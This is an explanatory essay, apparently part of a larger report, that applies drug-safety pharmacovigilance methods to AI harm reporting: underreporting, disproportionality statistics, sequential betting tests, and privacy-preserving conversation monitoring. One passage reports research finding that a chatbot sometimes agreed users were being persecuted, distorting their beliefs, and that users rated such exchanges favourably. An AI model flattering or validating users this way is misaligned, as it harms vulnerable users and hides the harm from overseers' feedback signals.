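Underreporting makes report counts too low, and because the share of harms reported varies between products, it also makes the counts unreliable for comparing them. Suppose that products A and B each harm 1,000 people, and that users or their doctors report 6% of the harms from A and 2% of those from B. The regulator receives 60 reports about A and 20 about B, so A looks three times as dangerous although the two are equally harmful. Uneven reporting can also hide a real difference. If B had harmed 3,000 people, the regulator would have received 60 reports about each.

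The number of reports depends on three quantities:

reports = people exposed × risk of harm × share of harms reported

Drug regulators can often use prescriptions or sales to estimate how many patients take a drug, but they still don't know how often it causes harm or what share of that harm is reported. If reports per patient double, the drug may be harming patients twice as often, or people may have become twice as likely to report harm.

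Statins provide a real example much like the invented one. In *Estimating the extent of reporting to FDA*, McAdams, Staffa and Dal Pan (2008) studied patients hospitalized with rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue. They estimated that the FDA had received reports of 5.0% of cases in people taking atorvastatin and 31.2% of cases in people taking cerivastatin, which its manufacturer later withdrew. If each drug had caused 1,000 cases, the FDA would have received 50 reports for atorvastatin and 312 for cerivastatin. Cerivastatin was the more dangerous drug, but the raw counts would have exaggerated the difference about sixfold.

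Two other comparisons show similar gaps. *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (Miller and colleagues, 2020) compared reports to VAERS with rates from the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a US system that searches patients' health records. *Underreporting of suspected adverse drug reactions to newly marketed ("black triangle") drugs* (Martin, Kapoor and colleagues, 1998) used questionnaires on which English general practitioners had listed 3,045 suspected reactions to ten new drugs. The doctors said they had sent Yellow Cards for 9% of them.

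| Harm | Lower share reported | Higher share reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhabdomyolysis with a statin | 5.0% (atorvastatin) | 31.2% (cerivastatin) | McAdams and colleagues |
| Rhabdomyolysis with cerivastatin | 14.8% (before a warning letter) | 35.0% (after it) | McAdams and colleagues |
| Anaphylaxis after a flu vaccine | 13% (influenza vaccine) | 76% (2009 pandemic vaccine) | Miller and colleagues |
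| Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a vaccine | 12% (2012–13 seasonal flu vaccine) | 64% (HPV vaccine) | Miller and colleagues |
| Suspected reaction to a new drug | 6.5% (minor and already on the label) | 32.1% (serious and not on the label) | Martin and colleagues |

### What makes a report more likely

Doctors are somewhat more likely to report serious reactions, but they seem to respond more to whether a reaction is unexpected than to severity alone. The English doctors reported 10.9% of serious reactions that the label already mentioned, compared with 6.5% of minor ones. They reported 32.1% of serious reactions that the label did not mention, though the groups of serious reactions were small (7 of 64 and 26 of 81 were reported). In the eye-drop data, effects missing from the label also made up a larger share of spontaneous reports (25%) than of the reactions that patients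 described by phone (3%).

This selectivity is partly useful, since a regulator mainly wants to hear about serious harms it doesn't yet know about. But in England, two-thirds of such reactions to drugs marked with a black triangle still went unreported, although the symbol means doctors should report every reaction. In the hospital studies that Hazell and Shakir reviewed, the median underreporting rate was 95% even for the more serious reactions.

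The evidence is mixed on whether doctors report reactions more diligently when a drug is new. In 1984 J. C. P. Weber described what is now called the Weber effect, in which reports on a drug peak about two years after its approval. Mittmann and colleagues cite surveys that partly support this, in which general practitioners in Spain and France reported a larger share of reactions when the drug was new. But in 2014 Hoffman and colleagues looked at 62 drugs that the FDA had approved between 2006 and 2010, and found that most did not follow Weber's pattern. A peak in reports could also come from a peak in prescriptions, so we can't tell from the count alone whether doctors are reporting a larger share of reactions. Official reminders that a drug is new, such as the black triangle, don't reliably increase reporting. In *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology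 healthcare professionals* (2018), Thorne, Bruggink and colleagues surveyed 125 British cancer clinicians, and more than half said a black triangle made no difference to their reporting.

Publicity has a clearer effect on reporting. After a letter warned doctors about cerivastatin, the estimated share of cases reported rose from 14.8% to 35.0%, enough to more than double the count with no change in the drug's risk. Graeff, Wehler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions*, cite a case in which patients' share of the reports rose from 23.5% to 98.6% when the media discussed possible psychiatric effects of hormonal contraceptives. Many of the extra reports may describe real harms that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, so publicity can make the data on one product more complete, which also makes them harder to compare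 with data on other products.

Lawsuits can have a similar effect. Stobaugh and colleagues found in 2013 that lawyers had filed about 88% of the FDA's reports linking the acne drug isotretinoin to inflammatory bowel disease, compared with less than 4% of reports on drugs in general. The patients may well have been ill, but the number of reports mostly reflected the litigation.

The reactions regulators hear about also depend on who reports them. Aung and colleagues describe a Dutch study in which pharmacists tended to report reactions affecting the skin and eyes, while doctors more often reported heart, liver and psychiatric problems. Graeff and colleagues compared 2,022 reports sent to a German doctors' commission with 2,215 reactions that trained staff had identified in emergency departments. People aged 80 or over made up 27.3% of the emergency cases but only 10.8% of the reports. Emergency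 departments see older and sicker patients, which explains some of the gap. But old people also take more drugs, which makes it harder to suspect a particular one.

A change in reporting rules can greatly alter the data. The European Union gave drug companies until November 2017 to start forwarding all reports of non-serious reactions to EudraVigilance. In *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues (2026) found that reports rose from 5.6 per 10,000 patients with a prescription in 2017 to 12.3 in 2018. Reports of serious reactions stayed at around 3 per 10,000, so their share of the total fell from more than half to about a quarter. From 2012 to 2021, the rate of non-serious reports from consumers rose 32.5-fold. In *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, Leitzen, Dubrall and colleagues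 (2021) found a similar jump in reports about children, which almost doubled in 2018.

The rise in German reports may simply reflect companies passing on complaints that they would previously have kept. Drugs had not become twice as dangerous in a year, and people had not necessarily become much more willing to report. Dubrall and colleagues add that most older studies of underreporting are probably out of date, because the rules have changed so much and those studies mainly covered health professionals.

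### Which biases to expect with AI

The 94% figure can't be used to estimate how many AI harms go unreported, because the products, reporters and channels are all different. But several of the biases have causes that apply just as well to AI.

Publicity is the most obvious factor. Dai and colleagues contrast the widely shared complaints about the GPT-4o update with Reddit threads from around the same time, in which people described relatives who had developed "spiritual delusions" while using ChatGPT. Some cases had gone on for weeks, so the update could not fully explain them. National magazines covered the story, but OpenAI did not respond as quickly as it had when it reversed the update. Dai and colleagues think the main reason is that this problem was harder to fix. They also suspect that likes and reposts on Twitter served as a rough count of how many people had the same complaint, whereas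 Reddit threads and magazine features presented individual stories. This second explanation is a guess, but it fits the drug evidence that attention affects which harms people count.

Faults that affect few people may produce no reports at all. If a fault harms 20 people and each has a 6% chance of reporting it, there is a 29% chance that nobody does (0.94^20). At a 2% reporting rate, that chance is 67%. If only one report arrives, the person reading it can't tell whether the fault affected one user or 50.

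Users often can't recognise a harm from AI. A person who feels sick after taking a tablet knows that something is wrong, but a person who gets a confident, false account of a tax rule may not find out for a year, and may then blame the tax office. Discrimination is even harder to recognise from a single case. Dai and colleagues give the example of a bank's loan algorithm that turns down financially healthy Black applicants more often than others. Each applicant sees only one decision, so someone has to put many cases together to see the pattern.

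Users may like the answers that harm them. In January 2026 Anthropic researchers published *Who's in Charge?*, an automated search of 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, such as Claude agreeing that others were persecuting the user. Severe examples occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users rated the riskier exchanges more favourably than others. A company that relied on the thumbs-down button would have missed these cases or counted them as successes. The people in most trouble may also be the least able to report it, which is a good reason to accept reports from relatives, as Dai and colleagues propose.

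Language probably also affects what gets reported. Between 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation asked volunteers to install a browser extension and flag YouTube videos they regretted watching. Non-English speakers were the worst affected by YouTube's recommendations. If AI models also work less well in other languages, and the reporting form and the staff who read it use mainly English, people who use those other languages will run into more problems and find them harder to report.

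The loss in Ghana has a close parallel in AI. Many people use a model through another company's product, such as a hospital's note-taking tool or a shop's customer service chatbot. If they complain at all, they complain to the hospital or shop. The model's developer may never hear these complaints unless a contract or law requires the hospital or shop to pass them on.

Reports about AI models may also show something like a Weber effect. Researchers and journalists rush to test each new model, while older versions keep running in other companies' products with few people testing them. A drop in reports six months after release could mean that the developer has fixed the faults or that testers have moved on to the next model.

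### Missing denominators

Without usage figures, nobody can tell whether a model with many reports is dangerous or just widely used. Suppose two chatbots each harm one user in 100,000, and 5% of those harmred report it. A chatbot with 200 million users would harm 2,000 people and receive 100 reports, while one with 2 million users would harm 20 and receive one. A public database would show 100 times as many reports for the larger chatbot, even though the two are equally safe, and the only report about the smaller one would look like an isolated complaint.

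The denominator for unsafe painkiller doses is the number of people who ask about painkillers, not the total number of users, and it should preferably be broken down by model version and language. Developers can work this out from their logs, but outsiders usually can't. Dai and colleagues describe an analysis of posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, which found that posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support increased substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers could have spotted this trend almost as it happened, but without usage data they could not say what share of ChatGPT's users it represented.

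### Looking for harms instead of waiting

Active surveillance means looking for harms systematically in records or usage data instead of waiting for reports. In medicine, researchers measure underreporting by comparing reports with the more thorough counts that active surveillance produces. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, for example, covers a known group of patients, so researchers can calculate how often a reaction follows a vaccine. Active surveillance costs more than collecting reports, and it also misses some harms. The German emergency departments needed trained staff and patients' written consent, and they saw only reactions bad enough to bring someone to hospital.

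AI developers can do this more cheaply because most conversations with their hosted models already pass through their computers. The main obstacle is privacy. To address it, Anthropic built a system called Clio, which it described in December 2024. Claude summarises each conversation, leaving out details that could identify the user. Software then groups similar summaries, and Claude labels each group. The system discards groups that contain too few users, and staff look at the labelled groups instead of reading conversations. This lets them notice kinds of use or misuse that nobody thought to search for.

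Clio doesn't replace reports. Dai and colleagues point out that a collection of all conversations gives different information from a set that users have flagged as harmful. A conversation that ends with a wrong dose looks like any other successful one unless the system checks the dose, and a log doesn't record what the user did next. The minimum group size protects individuals, but it can hide the rare faults that are already least likely to be reported. Developers also can't monitor conversations with models that people run on their own machines.

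OpenAI has published figures from a narrower kind of search. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed explicit signs of planning or intending suicide. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so those shares came to at least 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI could not have estimated these shares from a collection of Reddit threads.

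These figures still don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. Some users would have been in crisis anyway, and some may have found the conversation helpful. Even experts struggle to judge cause from individual cases. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* describes a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide in which investigators, who didn't know which patients had received it, attributed five deaths to the treatment, although three of those patients had been taking a placebo. To find out what a chatbot causes, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who don't use it, or users of one version with users of another.

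Outsiders see little of this work beyond what the companies choose to release. Anthropic has published papers and summary data based on Clio, but readers can't examine the underlying conversations or search them for other harms. Outsiders also can't check how often OpenAI's automated search wrongly flagged a novelist's question as a real crisis. A company could let independent researchers choose the questions and inspect the error rates without handing over anyone's conversations.

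Developers could also use these tools to measure their own reporting rates. Suppose a company draws a random sample of conversations about medicines and finds 50 unsafe doses, two of which users had flagged. The reporting rate would be 4%, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. With a larger sample, the company could compare rates across languages, products and age groups, and learn which users' complaints it isn't receiving.

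Outsiders can collect their own data by asking users to donate it, as Mozilla did with its browser extension. Dai and colleagues describe another such project, FairFare, which collected pay data from ride-hailing drivers and led to changes in the law. Volunteers are not typical users, and researchers usually have to decide in advance what to measure. But they know how many people took part and how much each person used the product, so they have a denominator that doesn't depend on the company.

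## How can a real pattern be found in noisy reports?

Analysts can compare the reports on one product with the reports on others even when they don't know how many people use each product. If liver damage makes up 4% of the reports on one drug but only 1% of the reports on all the rest, analysts should investigate why. Drug regulators have used this comparison, called disproportionality analysis, for routine screening since the late 1990s. The same calculation would work on reports about AI models, though analysts could make most of the same mistakes.

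### Two ratios from four numbers

Suppose that a public database holds 21,000 reports about AI models, of which 1,000 concern model A. Some reports describe a particular harm, X.

| | Reports of X | Other reports | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 (a) | 960 (b) | 1,000 |
| All other models | 200 (c) | 19,800 (d) | 20,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) divides X's share of the reports on model A by its share of the reports on all other models:

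PRR = (a/(a + b)) ÷ (c/(c + d)) = 4% ÷ 1% = 4

The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a/b) ÷ (c/d) = (40/960) ÷ (200/19,800) ≈ 4.1

The two ratios are close whenever the harm makes up a small share of all reports. *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio* (2004) argued for the odds ratio because it lets analysts treat the database like a case-control study, with reports of X as the cases and other reports as the controls. In practice the choice seems to matter little. According to *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*, the European research project PROTECT concluded that analysts could choose mainly by ease of use. The alarm threshold matters more, because it determines how early alarms come and how many of them staff have to investigate.

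The customary thresholds come from *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001), which used Britain's Yellow Card reports. They are at least three reports, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the four numbers differ from what we would expect if the product and the harm were unrelated. If they were unrelated, chance would produce a value of 4 or more a little less than 5% of the time. Model A passes easily, with a chi-squared value of about 76. Another common rule, which EMA has used, requires three reports and a PRR whose 95% confidence interval lies entirely above 1.

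An alarm under either rule shows only that people report X unusually often for this model. Suppose a newspaper runs a story about model A and X, and reports of X on that model triple to 120. The model now has 1,080 reports, 11% of which concern X. The PRR rises from 4 to about 11 and the ROR to about 12, although the model has not changed.

Reports linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism rose after a fraudulent and since retracted paper claimed a link. Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025), in *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis*, searched for these reports in VigiBase, the WHO's global database. They found one report up to 1998, when 0.03 would have been expected, and 42 in 1999, when 0.4 would have been expected.

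### Small counts and many comparisons

A ratio based on one or two reports can be very large. Suppose that model B has 100 reports in a database where one report in 10,000 concerns harm Z. We would expect 0.01 reports of Z on model B, so a single report is 100 times the expected number. That report could easily be a coincidence or a mistake.

Bayesian methods deal with this by starting from the assumption that the product and the harm are unrelated, and moving away from it only as reports accumulate. Statisticians call the effect *shrinkage*. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs VigiBase, uses a measure called the *information component* (IC). A common version is:

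expected = (reports on the product × reports of the harm) ÷ all reports

IC = log₂((observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5))

An IC of 0 means that the database holds as many reports as expected, and each additional point means that the ratio of observed to expected reports doubles. The added halves hardly change ratios based on large counts but greatly reduce those based on small ones. For harm Z, the ratio inside the logarithm falls from 100 to 2.9 (1.5 ÷ 0.51). If model B had instead received 100 reports of a harm with one expected, the ratio would fall only to 67. For model A and harm X, where the expected number is 11.4, it falls from 3.5 to 3.4, which gives an IC of about 1.8. Analysts usually raise an alarm only if the lower end of the IC's 95% interval is above zero. Model A's reports of X would meet that condition, but the single report of Z would not.

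The *empirical Bayes geometric mean* (EBGM) shrinks each ratio by an amount estimated from the database itself. Its algorithm compares observed with expected counts for every pair of product and harm to estimate how widely the true ratios vary, then combines that estimate with each pair's own count. A ratio based on two reports ends up near the typical ratio, while one based on several hundred hardly changes. According to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, the usual threshold is that the lower end of the EBGM's 90% interval must be at least 2.

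Published studies sometimes describe the EBGM incorrectly. *Safety assessment of laronidase* prints its formula as the plain ratio of observed to expected reports. That formula contains no shrinkage, so anyone who used it would have no protection against unreliable ratios from small counts.

Shrinkage also does not fully solve the problem of making many comparisons. A database covering 50 models and 200 kinds of harm contains 10,000 model-harm pairs. Even if no model differed from any other, a rule with a 2.5% chance of flagging each pair would produce about 250 false alarms.

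The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which makes the test for each pair stricter in proportion to the number of pairs. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) applied it when comparing two drugs for lung scarring in *Post-marketing safety concerns with pirfenidone and nintedanib*. A less strict method limits the expected share of alarms that are false. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* added this method to the three usual thresholds. Both corrections make it easier to miss a weak but real pattern.

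Wang and colleagues also counted a reaction only if the PRR, the ROR and two Bayesian methods all flagged it. This removes some flukes caused by small counts. But all four methods use the same four numbers, so if publicity or duplicate reports have distorted those numbers, the methods will probably all give the same wrong answer.

### How other reports hide or create a pattern

A flood of reports about one product can hide a problem with another. Suppose a scandal adds 1,000 reports of X on model C to the original table. X now makes up 1,200 of the 21,000 reports on models other than A, or 5.7%. Model A's share is still 4%, so its PRR drops from 4 to 0.7 and the alarm disappears. Drug safety specialists call this *masking*.

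Fusaroli and colleagues found a real case of masking involving the antidepressant venlafaxine and rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that is a well-known side effect of statins. Statins accounted for so many of the rhabdomyolysis reports that the pattern for venlafaxine did not stand out until 2010. When Fusaroli and colleagues removed the statin reports, the pattern was visible in 2003, with 14 reports where 6 were expected.

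Duplicates cause the opposite error. If a patient, a doctor and the manufacturer all report the same case, one event can meet the three-report minimum. Lawsuits can produce a subtler kind of duplication, in which many people send nearly identical accounts. In VigiBase, 886 reports linked the cancer drug docetaxel to anhedonia, a loss of the ability to feel pleasure, when 101 were expected. But 95% of them listed the same seven complaints, including hair loss, anxiety and "discomfort". That combination appeared only six other times in the database. Fusaroli and colleagues concluded that the reports probably came from a single court case. Without reports of that kind, 67 remained, fewer than the 97 expected.

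A product can also attract reports of a harm because of who uses it. People taking insulin have more strokes reported than expected (167 against 114), but diabetes itself raises the risk of stroke. Among reports that gave diabetes as the reason for treatment, there were only 81 strokes against an expected 166. Similarly, an AI companion would probably attract more reports about loneliness than a coding assistant, even if it made nobody lonelier. It would be fairer to compare it with other companion products.

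But narrowing the comparison can introduce new errors. The cancer drug pembrolizumab can damage the heart, and VigiBase contains 359 reports of heart failure in patients taking it, against an expected 152. When Fusaroli and colleagues looked only at serious reports, the excess disappeared (261 against an expected 291). Patients on pembrolizumab are often very ill, so even their reports of ordinary side effects tend to count as serious, which makes heart failure a smaller share of the drug's serious reports. An AI company that analysed only its most severe reports could miss a real pattern in the same way.

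### How well the methods find known reactions

Evans and colleagues tried their thresholds on 15 recently launched drugs that had especially large numbers of reports. Between 1996 and 1998, 481 drug-reaction pairs met the thresholds. Of these, 70% were already known reactions and 13% probably came from the patient's disease. The remaining 17%, about 80 pairs, needed further evaluation. The known reactions show that the method picks up real effects, but staff had to go through roughly six pairs to find each one worth investigating.

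Statistical screening can also detect reactions earlier than routine monitoring. An EMA study of drugs authorised across the European Union found that it could have done so for about 54% of important reactions, according to PharmTech's *EMA Database Aids Safety Monitoring*. EMA recommended using both methods, and its *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* advises supplementing disproportionality with other statistical and clinical summaries.

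No single method works best everywhere. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Hammad, Naylor and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison across databases held by regulators, international bodies and drug companies. Methods that caught more real reactions tended to raise more false alarms, and results depended heavily on the database and the thresholds. Alarms also became less reliable the longer a drug had been on the market. The operators of a new AI reporting system therefore couldn't copy the drug thresholds and expect the same performance. They would need to test the thresholds on known faults.

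Such tests need a list of right answers, and drug researchers don't have a definitive one. *A Data-Driven Reference Standard for Adverse Drug Reaction (RS-ADR) Signal Assessment* lists several that researchers have assembled. One contains 62 real reactions and 75 false ones, while another contains 141,729 real and 2,330 false. A method would look far more accurate on the second list because nearly every alarm would be correct.

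Even with better data, there is a trade-off between missed reactions and false alarms. *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series for Drug Safety Signal Detection* examined a method that uses health records to compare periods when a patient was taking a drug with periods when the same patient was not. When an alarm in any one of four databases was enough to flag a drug-reaction pair, the method caught 88% of known reactions but correctly cleared only 41% of pairs with no known link. When an alarm was required in all four, it cleared 90% of those pairs but caught only 13% of known reactions.

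### Studies that mistake a ratio for a risk

The PRR depends partly on how many other complaints a model receives, so a PRR of 4 does not mean that model A is four times as likely to cause harm X. Suppose the developer fixes an annoying but harmless bug, and other complaints about model A fall from the 960 in the original table to 460. X now makes up 40 of 500 reports, or 8%, and the PRR doubles to 8 even though X is no more common than before.

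Many published studies overlook this. The FDA's public database makes it easy to calculate ratios for any drug, and Fusaroli and colleagues think large language models have added to the resulting surge of papers. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* describes what critics call "pharmacovigilance syndrome", the habit of using the ratios to claim that a drug causes a reaction, to estimate how common the reaction is, or to rank drugs by safety.

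These results can be hard to interpret. For example, the study by Wang and colleagues listed collapsed lung (pneumothorax) as an unexpected signal for pirfenidone, one of the two lung drugs. But collapsed lung is also a known complication of the disease that pirfenidone treats, which could explain the reports.

Some well-known alarms have turned out to be false. Early analyses found a disproportionate number of reports of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, among people taking statins. An FDA investigation and later studies of patients found no increased risk. Similar analyses suggested SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs, caused acute kidney injury. The association disappeared when researchers compared these drugs with suitable alternatives instead of with the whole database, and later studies suggested the drugs may protect the kidneys.

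Hammad and colleagues also cite a review of 100 disproportionality studies, which found that 78% did not clearly define the cases, the reactions or the comparison, and that 32% did not specify a threshold for an alarm. A researcher who hasn't fixed these choices in advance can try several and publish the most striking result. Hammad and colleagues work for the drug company Takeda, which has an interest in discouraging alarming papers about drugs. But Fusaroli and three colleagues, who work at the Uppsala Monitoring Centre and its Dutch counterpart, make much the same criticism. They say that even a carefully adjusted ratio is not a relative risk and that someone with clinical knowledge has to read the reports.

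AI reports could be misused in the same way. Anyone could use a public database to quickly publish a ranking of "the most dangerous chatbots", and companies could use such rankings against their rivals.

### A test that runs as reports arrive

Disproportionality compares reports on different products. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, propose comparing the people who report problems with a single product against all the people who use it. They use this comparison to test whether the product harms some group of users more than others, and repeat the test each time a report arrives.

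The first step is to find each group's *base share*, meaning its share of everyone exposed to the product. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's users write in Spanish. The second step is to choose a factor, β (beta), by which a group must be overrepresented in reports before it matters. With β = 1.75, the test looks for convincing evidence that these users account for more than 17.5% of reports.

Spanish speakers might report more readily, so the third step allows for differences in reporting. Dai and colleagues define the *report-to-incidence ratio* as the chance that a person submits a report, true or false, divided by the chance that the person suffers the harm. The administrator has to assume a limit, b, on how far any group's ratio can exceed the average. If b = 1.25, no group's ratio is assumed to be more than 25% above average.

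The two numbers together give a minimum for the group's *relative risk*, which is its rate of harm divided by the average rate. By Bayes' rule:

share of reports ÷ base share = relative risk × (group's report-to-incidence ratio ÷ average ratio)

If the left side is at least β and the final term is at most b, the relative risk is at least β/b. In the paper's example, β/b is 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, so the group suffers the harm at least 40% more often than average.

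The conclusion depends on how a group's report-to-incidence ratio compares with the average, which nobody can determine from the reports alone. The ratios can differ widely. The share of muscle-breakdown cases that reached the FDA differed about sixfold between two statins. If one group's ratio were six times the average, the group would have to be overrepresented more than sixfold in the reports before the test proved anything about harm.

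The last step is to decide when the evidence is strong enough. An administrator who runs an ordinary significance test after every report will eventually get a false alarm by chance. Dai and colleagues tried three tests that allow for constant checking, and one based on betting worked best overall.

Imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets, before each report arrives, that it will come from a Spanish speaker. The payouts are such that the gambler can't expect to make money if Spanish speakers account for 17.5% of reports or fewer. If the gambler grows rich anyway, their true share is probably higher. The test tracks the logarithm of the gambler's wealth, ω:

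new ω = old ω + ln(1 + λ(x − βμ))

Here μ is the base share, and x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise. The size of the bet, λ, lies between 0 and 1, and the algorithm adjusts it using only earlier reports. With λ = 0.5, each report from a Spanish speaker multiplies the gambler's wealth by about 1.41, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by about 0.91.

The test flags a group when the gambler's wealth reaches the number of groups divided by α, the acceptable chance of any false alarm. With 29 groups and α = 10%, the gambler must turn £1 into £290. If a group is not overrepresented, the chance of ever reaching that sum is at most 1 in 290, however often anyone checks, so the chance of any false alarm across all 29 groups is at most 10%. If Spanish speakers really sent 40% of reports, a gambler who kept λ at 0.5 would need about 70 reports on average to reach £290.

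The other two tests count reports from the group and raise an alarm when the count exceeds the expected number by a safety margin. The *finite-sample* test uses a wide margin that is valid for any number of reports. The *asymptotic* test uses a narrower margin that is strictly valid only for very large numbers of reports, so the researchers did not let it raise an alarm before the 25th report.

### Myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination

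Dai and colleagues tried the tests on VAERS reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after COVID-19 vaccination. We now know that the vaccines raised the risk mainly in young men. They divided vaccinated people into 29 overlapping groups by age and sex, and replayed the reports in the order they arrived in 2021. This table shows when each test would have flagged the two groups of young males, with α set at 10%.

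| Test | β | Men aged 18–29 | Males aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymptotic | 2.0 | 34 reports (22 February) | 256 reports (10 May) |
| Asymptotic | 3.0 | 70 reports (30 March) | 324 reports (18 May) |
| Betting | 2.0 | 61 reports (23 March) | 241 reports (8 May) |
| Betting | 3.0 | 80 reports (5 April) | 302 reports (15 May) |
| Finite-sample | 2.0 | 69 reports (28 March) | 530 reports (30 May) |
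| Finite-sample | 3.0 | 111 reports (20 April) | 612 reports (6 June) |

Every version flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. The younger group came later partly because the FDA did not authorise a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until 10 May. Early case studies had reported myocarditis but had not established who was most at risk. Later analyses confirmed the pattern in young men.

The order in which reports arrive affects how quickly the tests flag a group. The researchers shuffled the reports 100 times, with β set at 2. The asymptotic test flagged a group within 100 reports in every shuffle, the betting test in about 80 shuffles, and the finite-sample test in about 20.

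The result is promising, but the researchers had two advantages that a regulator in February 2021 would have lacked. First, they knew to look at myocarditis. A regulator would have had to get that hint from the early case studies, or test hundreds of reactions at once, which would have delayed any alarm. Second, the researchers knew which groups to expect on the list, although the test itself treated all 29 alike.

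The base shares were estimates too. The government data gave vaccination rates by age and by sex, but not for combinations such as men aged 18 to 29. Dai and colleagues estimated these by multiplying the two shares, which assumes that the balance of men and women was the same at every age. They also treated the shares as constant, even though the vaccinated population was changing rapidly that spring. Young men also have more myocarditis than most people even without a vaccine, so their overrepresentation alone could not show that the vaccine was responsible.

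In a second experiment, with less favorable reporting, Dai and colleagues used real data on mortgage applications to three large US lenders to simulate complaints from rejected applicants. They defined harm as the refusal of an applicant with healthy finances and divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age. With β at 1.2, the betting test needed about 400 to 640 complaints on average to flag its first group, depending on who complained. That group had a true relative risk of about 1.65 to 1.7, so the alarms reflected real disparities.

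But in one scenario, applicants with worse finances were more likely to complain, although the lender had better reasons to refuse them. With β at 1.6, the asymptotic test raised an alarm after an average of 271 complaints, and the first group it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05. Some groups' report-to-incidence ratios were up to 2.7 times the average, so b = 2.7 and the guaranteed minimum relative risk is 1.6/2.7, or about 0.6, which is no evidence of extra harm. The first group flagged by the betting test had a higher average relative risk, 1.71, but that test needed 1,688 complaints.

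### What has to change for AI

In a June 2026 paper on aggregated reporting, Dai and colleagues wrote that they knew of no public system in mainstream use that collects individual reports about an AI system and analyses them together. Existing AI incident databases mostly collect news stories about many different systems, so analysts can learn little about how one model behaves by counting the stories in each category. Developers may analyse the complaints they receive in aggregate without publishing the results.

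Anyone building a public system would first need to count reports by version. Suppose model A's 1,000 reports come equally from four versions, and 32 of the 40 reports of X concern the newest one. X then makes up 13% of that version's reports and about 1% of the reports on the older three. The overall PRR of 4 would hide the newest version's PRR of about 13 and wrongly suggest a problem with the older three.

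The sequential test can also compare versions of an AI model, because its groups don't have to be groups of people. Dai and colleagues suggest using it to check whether one batch of a medicine was faulty, and an AI version could be tested the same way. If the newest version handled 20% of conversations but attracted at least 45% of the reports of X, it would be overrepresented by a factor of at least 2.25. Assuming that its report-to-incidence ratio was at most 1.5 times the average, its relative risk would be at least 1.5. The developer would have to supply the version's share of conversations and update it daily during a launch.

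AI also needs an agreed vocabulary of harms. Drug regulators use MedDRA, a standard medical dictionary that groups specific terms under broader ones, but the choice of term can still decide the result. Fusaroli and colleagues found only three reports of "respiratory tract infection" with the cancer therapy tisagenlecleucel, against an expected two. When they included related terms such as pneumonia and sinusitis, they found 109 reports against an expected 83, enough to raise an alarm. With the psoriasis drug efalizumab, grouping reports under a broad category of nerve damage hid an excess of one specific type (10 reports against an expected 2).

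Without a shared vocabulary, one person might file a report of a model giving an unsafe painkiller dose under "medical misinformation", another under "hallucination" and a third under "self-harm". Each category might then have too few reports to trigger an alarm. A useful dictionary of AI faults would group narrow terms for particular faults under broader ones, so that analysts could check both levels.

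Language models could do much of the sorting. Dai and colleagues describe a hospital study that grouped clinicians' written feedback on an AI scribe, a tool that writes up appointments. The aim was to find types of error that could affect patients, such as mistakes with medicines taken on a schedule. Language models used this way can find patterns that nobody thought to add to the dictionary.

Switching to a new language model that labels reports differently can create a false pattern, such as a harm that seems to double overnight. The operator should relabel the old reports with the new model before comparing months. Software will also find clusters in random noise, so analysts should not test a cluster on the same reports that suggested it. They can test it on later reports instead.

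Deliberate manipulation is a bigger threat to AI reporting than to drug reporting. Dai and colleagues warn of "review bombing", in which a crowd floods a site with hostile ratings. A rule that requires only three reports makes sense when most reports come from doctors, but three people with a grudge could easily trigger it. The betting test is also vulnerable, because its guarantee does not cover coordinated reports.

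One defence, drawn from the docetaxel case, is to look for unusual combinations that recur in many reports. But a language model can write 1,000 accounts of the same invented harm, each in a different style. Checking that each report comes from a real conversation with the named model would be more reliable. Developers can do this for models they host, although people reporting something they saw on a relative's phone may have no conversation to share. Analysts could count verified and unverified reports separately and see whether both show the same pattern.

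### Testing a suspected fault directly

A few good reports can be stronger evidence than a high ratio of observed to expected reports. VigiBase holds 31 reports linking the asthma drug montelukast to abnormal sensitivity to sunlight, fewer than the expected 37, so no disproportionality test would flag it. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre nevertheless identified a signal in 2009 from 16 reports in eight countries. In four cases the problem cleared up when the patient stopped taking the drug, and in two of those it returned when the patient started again.

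With AI, investigators can often create this kind of evidence themselves. Suppose harm X is an unsafe painkiller dose. Investigators could ask model A and its competitors the same 1,000 questions. If model A gave an unsafe dose in 4% of replies and the others did so in 1%, that would be a real difference in failure rates on those questions. Even if a newspaper story tripled the number of reports, this result would not change.

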